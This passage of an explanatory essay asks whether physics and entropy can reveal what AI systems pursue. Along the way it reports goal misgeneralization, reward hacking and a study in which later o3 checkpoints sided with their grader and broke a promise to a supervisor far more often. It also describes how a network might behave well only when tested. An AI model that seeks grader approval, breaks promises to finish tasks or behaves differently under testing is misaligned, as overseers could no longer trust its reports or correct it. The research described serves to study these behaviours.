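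The formula also gives the minimum energy for other strategies. If Alice had to contradict herself whenever Bob repeated a question, she would also need two units per answer. She would need one unit if she always said yes or always said no, and none if she answered at random. The minimum energy thus depends on how elaborate a behaviour is, but it can be the same for a behaviour and its opposite. Thompson and colleagues take the strategy as given, so their theory doesn't explain why Alice should be consistent. Several goals could lie behind her strategy, since she might want to tell the truth or only want Bob to think that she does.

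The amount of memory a behaviour requires is another measure of its difficulty. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses the least information about the past that an agent must keep to carry out a strategy. For instance, an agent that watches coin tosses and announces whether each one matches the toss before last has to remember two bits. It would need the same two bits to give the wrong answer every time. The paper also identifies pairs of strategies in which the one that takes more memory for a classical agent takes less for a quantum agent. So even a ranking of behaviours by difficulty depends partly on the machine, and it would be a poor guide to what an agent is trying to achieve.

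### Rewards as predictable percepts

Fiderer and colleagues also suggest rewarding an agent with percepts that it can predict and therefore turn into work. Their two-action environment already does this to some extent, since only action 0 returns a predictable percept, which a designer could regard as the reward. But the most efficient agent still chooses action 1 in some rounds, because unrecorded randomness also yields work.

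A small change to the environment removes this conflict. The yields of the design below follow from their formula for the work rate, which is action uncertainty minus percept uncertainty, given the agent's memory, though the design itself is not in their paper. Each exchange uses two cells. The agent writes its choice, 0 or 1, in the first cell and lets heat randomize the second. The environment returns the first cell unchanged. It returns the second blank if the choice was 0 and random if it was 1. An agent that chooses 0 with probability p and keeps no record sends out h(p) + 1 bits of uncertainty and gets back h(p) + (1 − p), where h(p) is the entropy of its choice. The difference is p, so the most efficient agent always chooses 0 and extracts one unit per round.

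The design also works for rewards of different sizes. If a choice with reward r, between 0 and 1, returns a second cell with entropy 1 − r, the agent's work rate equals its average reward. For simple choices like these, maximizing work is the same problem as maximizing reward, which supports Fiderer and colleagues' suggestion.

The designer of the environment still decides what earns the reward. If choosing 1 brought back the blank cell instead, the best agent would always choose 1 and extract just as much work. Agents in this theory follow fixed rules tailored to one environment, so an agent built for the first version would keep choosing 0 after the switch and extract nothing. It is hard to say whether its goal had been to choose 0 or to obtain blank cells, since each brought about the other in its original environment. Its behaviour after the switch suggests the goal was to choose 0, but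 the goal of obtaining blank cells explains why a designer would have built it that way.

### Reward as energy

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put reward into the physics more directly. They start with the fact that confining a molecule to a fraction p of its box takes at least −kT ln p of work. They argue that making a decision is similar, because it narrows a broad range of likely actions to a few, and this uses up energy, time or some other resource. For example, an antelope that considered every escape route would probably be caught before it chose one. They assume that the amount of resource a change requires depends only on probability, adds up over successive steps, and is greater for less probable events. From these assumptions they derive that the amount is proportional to −ln p. The amount needed per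 bit depends on the device, so turning a train around takes more than turning over a coin.

Their decision-maker starts with probabilities p₀(x) for its possible actions and moves to new probabilities p(x) that maximize

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / p₀(x)].

The first term is the expected gain, where U(x) is the gain from action x. The second is the cost of changing the probabilities, and a larger β means that change is cheaper. The best choice is

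p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists use the same formula for a system in contact with a heat bath, which is more likely to be in states of low energy. Here a high gain plays the part of a low energy.

Suppose that two actions are equally likely at first, that they bring gains of 1 and 0, and that β is ln 4, or about 1.39. The decision-maker then chooses the better action 80% of the time, for a gain of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.14, which leaves 0.66. Always choosing the better action would bring a gain of 1 and a penalty of 0.50, while keeping the original probabilities would bring a gain of 0.50 and no penalty, so either would leave 0.50.

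The same formula describes a common way of training language models. Engineers reward a model's outputs but subtract a penalty if its probabilities move away from those of a reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal result is the reference model's probability for each output, multiplied by exp(r/λ) and rescaled, where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), this holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness, although practical algorithms only approximate the objective. For example, if λ is 0.1 and one answer earns a reward one point higher than all the others, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. If the reference model gave that answer 1% of the time, its probability would rise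 to 99.6%.

Of the three approaches, this one is the closest to the training of neural networks, and U is a definite place where a goal could enter. The approach also supports the abstract reading, because Ortega and Braun's derivation allows costs to be measured in dollars or time as well as energy. But they describe U as imposed on the decision-maker, so the goal again comes from outside.

Inferring U from behaviour is also hard. Almost any change from p₀ to p is optimal for some U, namely U(x) = (1/β) ln [p(x)/p₀(x)] plus any constant. An agent that chooses one of two actions 80% of the time might have started with equal odds and responded to a gain, or it might have started with 80:20 odds and have no preference. For a language model, engineers know the reference model and can calculate which reward would make the trained model optimal, but this doesn't establish that anything inside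 the model represents that reward.

This formula does not even distinguish goals from beliefs, since the same probabilities can describe what an agent pursues or what it expects. Ortega and Braun also apply it to observers, for whom p₀ is an initial belief and U distorts it. An observer with a very large β expects only the best outcome. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* derives the training objective from a belief update, in which the reference model is the initial belief and the assumption that the new model is optimal serves as evidence.

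### Opposite goals with the same work rate

Without an added reward, the work rate can be the same for agents that pursue opposite outcomes. The following counterexample is not from the literature but uses Fiderer and colleagues' formula. Suppose the environment is a noisy channel that returns the agent's action as the next percept but flips it with probability 0.1. An agent that always plays 0 produces a percept of 0 in 90% of rounds, and one that always plays 1 produces a percept of 1 just as often.

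Both agents need only one memory state. Their actions are certain and their percepts have an uncertainty of h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so both have a work rate of −0.469. The noise adds uncertainty to any action except a fair coin toss, so the best possible work rate is zero, and only agents that choose each action with even odds, whatever their memory state, can reach it. Half of their percepts are 0s and half are 1s, so an agent that maximized work would pursue neither outcome.

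One objection is that an agent that always plays 0 has a habit but no goal, since it would keep playing 0 even if that stopped producing 0s. The example meets the minimal definition of a goal if the channel reverses the effect of the actions every second round. An agent that seeks 0s then has to alternate between the two actions, and so does an agent that seeks 1s, starting with the other action. Each needs two memory states to keep track of the rounds, and each succeeds 90% of the time. Both still have a work rate of −0.469.

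Entropy depends on a set of probabilities but not on which symbol has which probability. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 throughout, the channel stays the same and the agent that seeks 0s becomes the one that seeks 1s. Every entropy is unchanged, and so is everything calculated from entropies, including the work rate, the predictive gap and the information stored in memory. No quantity of this kind can therefore be higher for an agent that seeks one outcome than for its counterpart that seeks the other, when swapping the two outcomes leaves the environment unchanged.

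A defender of the theory could reply that real environments are seldom so symmetrical. For an animal, for example, food and poison differ in far more than their labels. In the environment with two actions, the most efficient agent receives a 0 in about 85% of rounds, so maximizing work favours that outcome. An agent that always plays 0 to obtain 0s has a work rate of zero, while one that always plays 1 to obtain 1s has a work rate of −1 and receives a 1 only half the time. If agents survived only by extracting work, those that sought 0s would have a clear advantage.

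The reply is right that a richer environment can let an agent give up less work for some goals than for others. But the difference comes from how predictable the outcomes are, and swapping the labels in the environment would make 1s the goal with the smaller loss. The size of the loss also determines what an agent pursues only if the agent is selected for efficiency. The two agents in the noisy channel each give up 0.469 units per round to obtain their outcome. Such a loss might show that an agent is pursuing something other than work, but it could also come from poor design, and it doesn't reveal what the agent is pursuing.

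Physical symbols could also differ in energy, which would give an agent a reason to prefer some of them. Fiderer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all symbols have equal energy. Without that assumption, the theory could represent a preference as a difference in energy, but whoever built the cells would have chosen which symbols to favour.

### What a training reward leaves open

Rewards in machine learning do distinguish between outcomes. A reward of ten points for collecting a coin provides a reason to seek the coin that the work rate alone could not. But a network can receive a high reward in training by pursuing something else that usually leads to the same result. If such a network stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

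*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with simple video games. In CoinRun, a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished between colour and shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the way it learned.

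They also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, with a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue keys even when extra ones didn't help it get the reward.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour to decide whether it has a wrong goal or is merely failing. One treats the agent as optimizing some reward, and the other as following a fixed rule with no aim. If the first explains its actions better while its actual reward is low, the agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers commonly calculate how well a reward explains a course of action by making the action's probability proportional to the exponential of the reward, as in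 Ortega and Braun's formula when the agent starts with no leaning towards any action. So the mathematics of thermodynamics can help researchers infer goals, provided they first specify which goals are possible and how likely each one is.

Goal misgeneralization becomes less likely when training includes cases that separate the goals. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved results in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why such cases can have too little effect when they are rare. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training brings the average reward to within 0.02 of the best possible. If at most 2% of the training levels separate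 two goals, an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong one can still score within that margin. The paper's theorem shows only that training may produce such an agent, because it doesn't model which solutions a network finds more easily.

In their experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese or for keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents in two of the three environments kept learning the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. They then had an adversary select the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. With the most flexible adversary and that best reward calculated exactly, the agents learned the right goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two. With a rougher estimate of the best reward, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the environment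 with keys and chests.

Perfect training wouldn't settle which goal an agent has either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an agent that scores as well as possible in every training situation. If two goals call for the same behaviour in all of those situations, training may produce an agent that pursues either. In one example, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and all the training labels are right. An AI system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. These reports differ only when the code contains a fault that the engineer would miss. If the training labels instead contain mistakes that the system can learn to predict, imitating the engineer scores best. These results assume that training doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others, but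 real training may well do so, as the yellow gem suggests.

### Models that side with the grader

A language model might likewise learn to aim for high scores from whatever grades its answers. If the grader rewards what users and developers want, this looks the same as trying to help them. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too. They studied checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from one reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

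The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and users who preferred the alternative. For a second copy, they reversed the two preferences. If both copies tended to follow the grader, that couldn't be because they assumed users wanted whatever the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the study, describes three such style choices, including single or double quotation marks. Each set of documents described a conflict between two of four sources of preferences, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. To cover all six pairs, three style choices and both directions, the researchers trained 36 copies of each of the four checkpoints, then tested them on 14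 sets of coding tasks.

The choice of quotation marks shows again why entropy can't identify a goal. A model that always follows the grader writes single quotes in one copy and double quotes in the other. A model that always follows users does the opposite. Both models' choices are perfectly predictable within each copy, so their entropy is zero. The experiment can distinguish the models because it tracks which quotation marks satisfy the grader and which satisfy users in each copy.

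On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. Preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the trend doesn't seem to come from a general change in how the models responded to the documents.

A second experiment set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. The researchers compared copies trained to believe that the grader rewarded completion while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty with copies trained to believe the reverse. The figures show how often each version broke its promise:

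| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was thus more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A test that measured only how often it kept its promises could have made it look either more or less honest than the early one. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

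To check the method, they applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. It usually identified whether a model had been trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

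The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Even so, the study provides good evidence that what a model pursues can shift during training. The researchers' definition requires a reward-seeking model to represent its grader and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so it covers both the behavioural and the representational sense of a goal. It doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further modification.

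## Whether the results apply to digital computers

The trained networks in these experiments ran on digital chips, and the physics of ratchets may not apply to such chips for two reasons. Chips use far more energy than the second law requires, so its limits may never matter in practice. Engineers also design chips to keep thermal noise from disturbing a calculation, whereas thermal noise drives every jump of a ratchet.

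### How far chips are from the limit

At room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit arithmetic operation on an H100-class chip, and 11.68 picojoules for moving one bit to or from the chip's main memory. Newer chips use less energy per operation. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, and Wccftech gives its maximum power as 1,400 watts, which works out to 0.093 picojoules per operation.

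*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the energy models use per whole token. On NVIDIA's B200 chip, Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.312 when reasoning through problems.

| Step | Energy | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit operation, Blackwell Ultra | 0.093 picojoules | 3.3 × 10⁷ |
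| One 16-bit operation, H100 class | 0.52 picojoules | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| Moving one bit to or from memory, H100 class | 11.68 picojoules | 4.1 × 10⁹ |
| One token of conversation, Qwen 3 32B | 0.151 joules | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| One token of reasoning, Qwen 3 32B | 0.312 joules | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

How inefficient a chip is depends on which erasures are counted. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) compares a typical 1.8 joules per token with the energy needed to erase 12 bits, its working estimate for one token, and finds a ratio of about 5 × 10¹⁹. But a network performs something like a trillion operations to produce a token, and an ordinary chip erases intermediate results throughout. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) counts those erasures too. If each operation discards 16 bits, a network with 65 billion parameters must dissipate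 about 10⁻⁸ joules per token, and digital chips exceed the minimum calculated this way by a factor of about ten million. The figure for the H100 class agrees, since 180 million divided by 16 is about 11 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, closing a gap of ten million times would take 48 years.

The differences that matter in ratchet theory are tiny by comparison. In the environment with two actions, an agent that records its choices extracts 0.565 units less per round than one that doesn't, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. That is roughly 10⁻²⁰ of the energy Qwen uses per token of conversation. The second law still holds on the chip, but someone choosing between two networks by their electricity use could not detect a difference this small.

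### Why training doesn't favour efficient memory

The training loss contains no term for heat. Adding one would hardly change the energy used per token, because a standard network of a given shape performs the same multiplications for each token whatever its weights are.

Weights do affect how many tokens a model writes. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models and found that letting a model reason before answering multiplied its energy use by about 3.7 on average. They also mention methods for shortening that reasoning. A reward for brevity would therefore create some pressure to save energy, but the pressure would be crude, because the model that wrote fewer tokens used more energy in 18–24% of the pairs they compared. A model could also write briefly while pursuing almost any goal.

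Without much pressure to save energy, a network can store far more than it needs. To avoid repeating calculations, a transformer normally keeps two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token in every layer. A transformer with four layers and lists of 64 numbers stores 512 numbers per token, or 8,192 bits at 16 bits each. After 1,000 symbols of the golden mean process, it would store about 8 million bits, while the best extractor needs only one bit, to record the last symbol.

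Extra memory wastes energy on real chips, although in theory it needn't, because a ratchet with duplicate states can be perfectly efficient. Yang and Armour had four models write very long outputs and found that the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first. As the store of keys and values grew, each token took more work and there was room for fewer simultaneous requests. Engineers can reduce this energy, for instance by storing the keys and values less precisely, as Vartziotis and colleagues suggest, but the saving would be just as worthwhile for a model with a different goal.

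### Kiefer's argument about motivation

The best argument for the physical reading comes from Kiefer (2025) and doesn't rely on inefficiency. *On the possibility of deep alignment* argues that motivation depends on how a system's physics relates to its thinking. In Kiefer's account, living things maximize entropy under constraints, which roughly means that they keep changing in as many ways as their structure allows. The constraints hold their knowledge, which almost any material can store. A desire, however, has to produce action from within, and Kiefer thinks this requires the system's own random activity. The aim of maximizing entropy governs a system only if its thermodynamics directly carry out its thinking, so that physical variation in the material is itself variation in what the system believes.

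A digital chip fails this test by design. It treats each voltage as a 0 or a 1 and ignores smaller variations, and fluctuations large enough to matter would make the program fail. The program can calculate an entropy and choose actions that raise it, but this entropy is a number in memory, unconnected to the chip's own entropy. Kiefer compares this to a sign made of flaming letters. The message depends on the shape of the letters, and anything that glowed would work as well as fire.

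Kiefer argues that this lack of motivation predicts reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its sensors register no mess might switch off its camera. People do something similar when they take addictive drugs, but they can also change their own drives, for example by overcoming a fear. Kiefer argues that a simulated agent could judge such a change only by its current reward, so it would have no reason to stop exploiting that reward.

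Yet the robot has a goal under the minimal definition if, as circumstances change, it keeps finding ways to stop its sensors from registering a mess. Kiefer expects reward hacking to become more pronounced as agents become more sophisticated. Here, Kiefer therefore assumes that the robot reliably pursues something, and denies only that the pursuit comes from a motivation of its own.

Kiefer also makes the stronger claim that today's systems may only appear to be coherent agents, so predictions based on their apparent aims could fail in new circumstances. If so, these systems might lack goals even in the minimal sense. But experiments can test this claim without measuring entropy. When Højmark and colleagues changed what copies of o3 believed about the grader, the later checkpoints tended to change their behaviour to match. We would expect this of a system that seeks high scores, so it is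 some evidence against the stronger claim.

A language model normally picks its tokens using a pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number. Suppose engineers replaced only this generator with a circuit that amplifies thermal noise, which Kiefer accepts would be a first step towards the right kind of physics. Each possible answer would be as probable as before, so no test of what the model tends to bring about could detect the change.

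### Borrowed norms

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) address this question in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* by asking where rewards come from. Abel and colleagues had criticized the three dogmas in 2024. They are that reinforcement learning theory should centre on a model of the environment, that learning means finding the best policy, and that all goals amount to maximizing a single number. When an engineer supplies that number, Hamidi and Deacon write, the agent's norms are "borrowed, not generated". Rewarding the agent for curiosity doesn't change this, because the engineer chose that reward too.

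Hamidi and Deacon point out that tracing animals' drives to evolution doesn't remove this problem, because evolution needs things that already maintain and copy themselves. They therefore look for a self in thermodynamics, as a unit that keeps itself from decaying into equilibrium. A candle flame doesn't qualify because it uses up the conditions it depends on. Their example is a simple virus-like system with two chemical processes. One produces catalysts, and the other builds a container from a product of the first. The container holds the catalysts together, and the catalysts supply the material to repair it. This system can succeed or fail at persisting, whatever an observer thinks of it.

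As with Kiefer's robot, the conclusion is about whose goals they are. Hamidi and Deacon write that an agent with an engineer's reward can hardly have agency of its own, but such an agent could still pursue something. The word "borrowed" also fits some trained networks poorly. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, a goal that nobody had given it. Hamidi and Deacon could fairly reply that reaching the end did nothing to keep the agent in existence, but the agent had that goal even if the goal didn't serve it.

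Information ratchets don't meet this standard either. Hamidi and Deacon compare a true agent to a ratchet that builds and rebuilds its own pawl, the catch that stops it from slipping backwards. The ratchets that Boyd and colleagues describe spend none of the work they extract on maintaining themselves, and physicists choose the ratchets' energy levels. So we couldn't use the theorems about work extraction to identify the kind of self Hamidi and Deacon want, even in a device that literally runs on the order in a tape.

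Hamidi and Deacon don't rule out artificial selves. They call their scheme a "substrate-independent recipe", though they acknowledge that they haven't shown how it would work in a brain. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, go further and build mortality into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Their agent is part of an environment that can damage it, and unless it spends energy to prevent the damage, it drifts towards states where its actions have no effect. They use this drift as a stand-in for the second law and argue that it makes things matter to the agent.

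They have not yet tested the idea in simulations. If it is correct, a digital computer could run an agent with something at stake, which supports the abstract reading. Kiefer co-wrote the paper, but by the standard in Kiefer's own paper, the drift would be just another number in memory.

### What stays the same on a different chip

Defenders of the abstract reading can reply that people identify a system's goals from what it does in varied circumstances, or from what it computes. A more efficient chip needn't change either. Yang and Armour ran the same models on four kinds of hardware. Three of them used 0.53 to 2.2 times as much energy as the fourth, a workstation chip, while the models' scores differed by a median of only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy use by about a quarter without measurably changing the average score.

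Energy use per token can vary even when the model and the chip stay the same. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token when it handled up to 128 conversations at once, and 0.151 when it handled up to 512. If a model's goals depended on the heat it produced per token, they would change with the number of conversations it was handling.

A small difference in rounding between two chips could conceivably change what a model does in a rare case, and test scores might not show the change because they measure ability. But the rounding difference would be part of the computation, so researchers could look for it there.

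This reply is convincing against the claim that inefficiency rules out goals, but Kiefer's argument doesn't depend on inefficiency. A digital chip that used the least possible energy would still suppress its own noise, and a wasteful analogue device might not. Kiefer could say that behaviour and computation reveal only what a system appears to want. The remaining disagreement is partly about what should count as a goal. To predict what a network will do, people need an account that identifies goals from its behaviour, even if the goals they find depend partly on how they describe it. Kiefer's account is more relevant to whether anything matters to the network itself.

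### Optimization as the removal of entropy

Daniel C, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, relates optimization to physics without requiring the optimizer to be alive. Building materials can start out scattered in many ways and still end up as the same house, so the builder's work reduces uncertainty about where the materials are. But total entropy can't fall, so the builder has to make up for this reduction. An agent can do so by releasing heat or by filling its memory with a record of how things were. It can also use what it already knows without increasing entropy anywhere, as when a machine uses one copy of a tape to reset another to zeros.

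The usual definition of entropy depends on the probabilities someone assigns to a system's possible states, but a demon's ability to extract work shouldn't depend on what an onlooker believes. Daniel C therefore uses algorithmic entropy, roughly the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the system's exact state. By this measure, a tape with the first million binary digits of pi has low entropy whether or not anyone recognizes them.

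The account assumes that the laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, and that physicists can group microscopic states into larger ones so that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current group. A version of the second law of thermodynamics follows from these two assumptions. The account also assumes that the choice of programming language makes little difference to the length of the shortest program. None of these assumptions excludes digital chips, so the account should apply to them as they are.

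On a chip, though, the second law places almost no limit on what a network can optimize. Generating one token of conversation releases 0.151 joules of heat, which is enough to offset the removal of about 5 × 10¹⁹ bits of entropy elsewhere, or more than six million terabytes.

Algorithmic entropy, like ordinary entropy, is of little use for identifying which outcome a system favours, since a string of a million 0s and a string of a million 1s have shortest programs of almost the same length. Daniel C gives the example of a chess player who steers many different positions towards checkmate. A player trying to lose would also steer them towards a narrow set of final positions.

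### Hardware near the limit

Some experimental machines compute by letting a physical system settle rather than by flipping switches. Tkachenko calculated the minimum energy that one such design would need. In this design, a spring-like force pulls each artificial neuron towards the value given by the network's equations. When the input changes, the neurons settle into new positions, which represent the answer.

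The computation takes no net work if the input changes slowly enough. At the machine's fastest reliable speed, it takes at least about kT for each neuron in the widest layer, or around 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token for a large model. These figures leave out the energy for controlling the machine and storing its weights, and the design doesn't cover attention, so it couldn't yet run a transformer.

Tkachenko proved that the free energy of the settled network, which determines the work needed in the slow limit, is the same for all inputs and weights. A slow network that seeks coins would therefore need no work, and neither would one of the same shape that avoids them, so there would be no physical reason to prefer either.

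At higher speeds, efficiency favours some networks over others. The minimum work grows with the square of the distance the neurons move between one input and the next, so pressure to save energy would favour internal states that change no more than the task requires. This could make a network's memory more compact. But if two output neurons swapped roles, so that the network chose left wherever it had chosen right, the distances would be the same. The network would therefore need the same energy to pursue either outcome, unless the choice affected later inputs.

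Training such a network takes a few kT of energy per weight, however slowly the training runs. Tkachenko concludes that the minimum energy a neural network needs depends more on its memory than on its arithmetic. The training energy depends on the number of weights and on how far the examples push them in different directions, and neither can be used to determine what the network learns to pursue.

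Hardware near the limit might not satisfy Kiefer's account either. Tkachenko simulated a small network that recognized handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell to chance when the work dropped below the scale of thermal noise. This design therefore needs to keep the effect of noise small, as a digital chip does. Other machines use noise, including an eight-cell analogue processor mentioned by Tkachenko that draws random samples and inverts matrices. Kiefer thinks this kind of computing is enough to provide, on a small scale, the link between physics and thinking that motivation requires. A device for inverting matrices would then be a better candidate for motivation than a language model that breaks a promise to its supervisor to finish a task. Kiefer concedes a similar consequence of the account, that plankton are deeply aligned with human beings.

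Pressure to save energy might still help to expose a hidden goal. A network that behaves well during tests but pursues something else at other times has to keep track of whether it is being tested, which a network that simply did its task wouldn't need to do. If each stored bit took a noticeable share of the energy, selection for efficiency would tend to favour the simpler network. If the network with the hidden goal survived anyway, careful measurements might show that it stored one bit more than its task required. To find out what the bit was for, researchers would still have to change it and see how the network behaved.

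## What can be shown about models and goals without thermodynamics

An agent might have a model of its surroundings for reasons other than saving energy. Researchers in cybernetics, control theory and computer science have proved theorems that connect success at a task with having a model, without using the concepts of heat or work. If these theorems establish everything useful that the ratchet results do, people who study trained networks can leave out the physics.

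### Conant and Ashby's claim

Ashby's law of requisite variety inspired memory matching. He and Conant later argued, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), that anyone who designs a good regulator ends up building a model, a step engineers had treated as optional. Their theorem concerns a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple", which they concluded must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have matching structures.

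Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's proof establishes only that the regulator follows a deterministic policy, a rule that picks one action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby count this rule as the model, but it could pick the same action for every state. Suppose a room may be cold, mild or hot, and pressing a certain button brings it to 20 degrees from any of these states. The simplest successful regulator always presses the button. By Conant and Ashby's standard, this regulator models the room, even though it does the same thing whether the room is cold, mild or hot.

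The theorem also leaves out some successful regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. If the room had two buttons with the same effect, a regulator that chose between them at random would succeed just as often, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it because it would be needlessly complicated.

Control theorists have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which gives conditions under which a controller must contain a model of whatever disturbs it. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues set out its assumptions in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). The controller must be unable to influence the source of the disturbances, just as a ratchet can't influence its tape. It must have access to the complete state of the machinery it controls, and the whole system must eventually settle into the target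 states from any starting point. Few animals or robots meet all these conditions.

### Beliefs that an observer reads into a regulator

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator. They replaced the idea that a regulator is a model with the idea that an observer can interpret it as having one. In their deterministic set-up, the agent's internal state x determines its action. The environment, in state y, responds by moving to a new state and sending the agent a sensor reading, which determines the agent's next state.

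An observer then chooses a good set, which contains the pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of pairs R lies inside the good set and the combined system never leaves R once it is there. When the agent is in state x, the observer credits it with the belief that the environment is in one of the states

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

These beliefs specify which environment states are possible, but not how probable they are. To be consistent, each new belief must include every environment state that fits the old belief, the action and the sensor reading. Including more states amounts to forgetting something, which is allowed. Virgo and colleagues proved that the system never leaves R if and only if the beliefs defined by R are consistent. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as updating beliefs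 about its environment and acting in ways that those beliefs imply will keep it successful.

An imaginary thermostat has two internal states, heating and idle. In each step, heating warms the room by one degree and idling lets it cool by one. The sensor reads "low" at 18 degrees or below, "high" at 21 or above, and "fine" in between. A "low" reading starts the heating, "high" stops it, and "fine" changes nothing. If success means staying from 18 to 21 degrees, R contains six pairs of state and temperature: heating at 18, 19 or 20 degrees, and idle at 19, 20 or 21.

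While it is heating, the thermostat therefore "believes" that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees. After one more step of heating and a reading of "fine", only 19 and 20 are possible. But the thermostat is still in the same internal state, so its belief still includes 18, and it has lost information that it didn't need.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has one internal state and no sensors. An observer can credit it with believing that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes each time he rules out a suspect. They don't give a general account of what makes a model non-trivial, leaving that to later work.

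Memory matching means that an efficient extractor cannot use the doorstop's solution when its tape has a pattern to exploit. A regulator only has to stay inside the good set, and its surroundings may keep it there. Virgo and colleagues' theorem therefore covers far more systems than memory matching does, but it implies much less about what those systems remember.

The goal in this theory is the good set, which the observer supplies. For a robot, it might be the designer's specification, and for an animal, a biologist's hypothesis about what evolution favoured. Virgo and colleagues stress that different observers may attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system. An observer could even put every possible pair into the good set, in which case anything would count as a good regulator.

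The system still limits which goals fit it. Suppose someone reverses the thermostat's wiring, so that it heats a warm room and idles in a cold one, and the room can't get hotter than 30 degrees. The thermostat is then a good regulator for an observer who wants the room at 30 degrees. But no observer could correctly call it a good regulator for 18 to 21 degrees, because the room's temperature leaves that range wherever it starts.

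### World models from general competence

Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that receive goals as instructions. If such an agent is competent at enough goals, anyone who watches its choices can work out a model of how its environment actually behaves.

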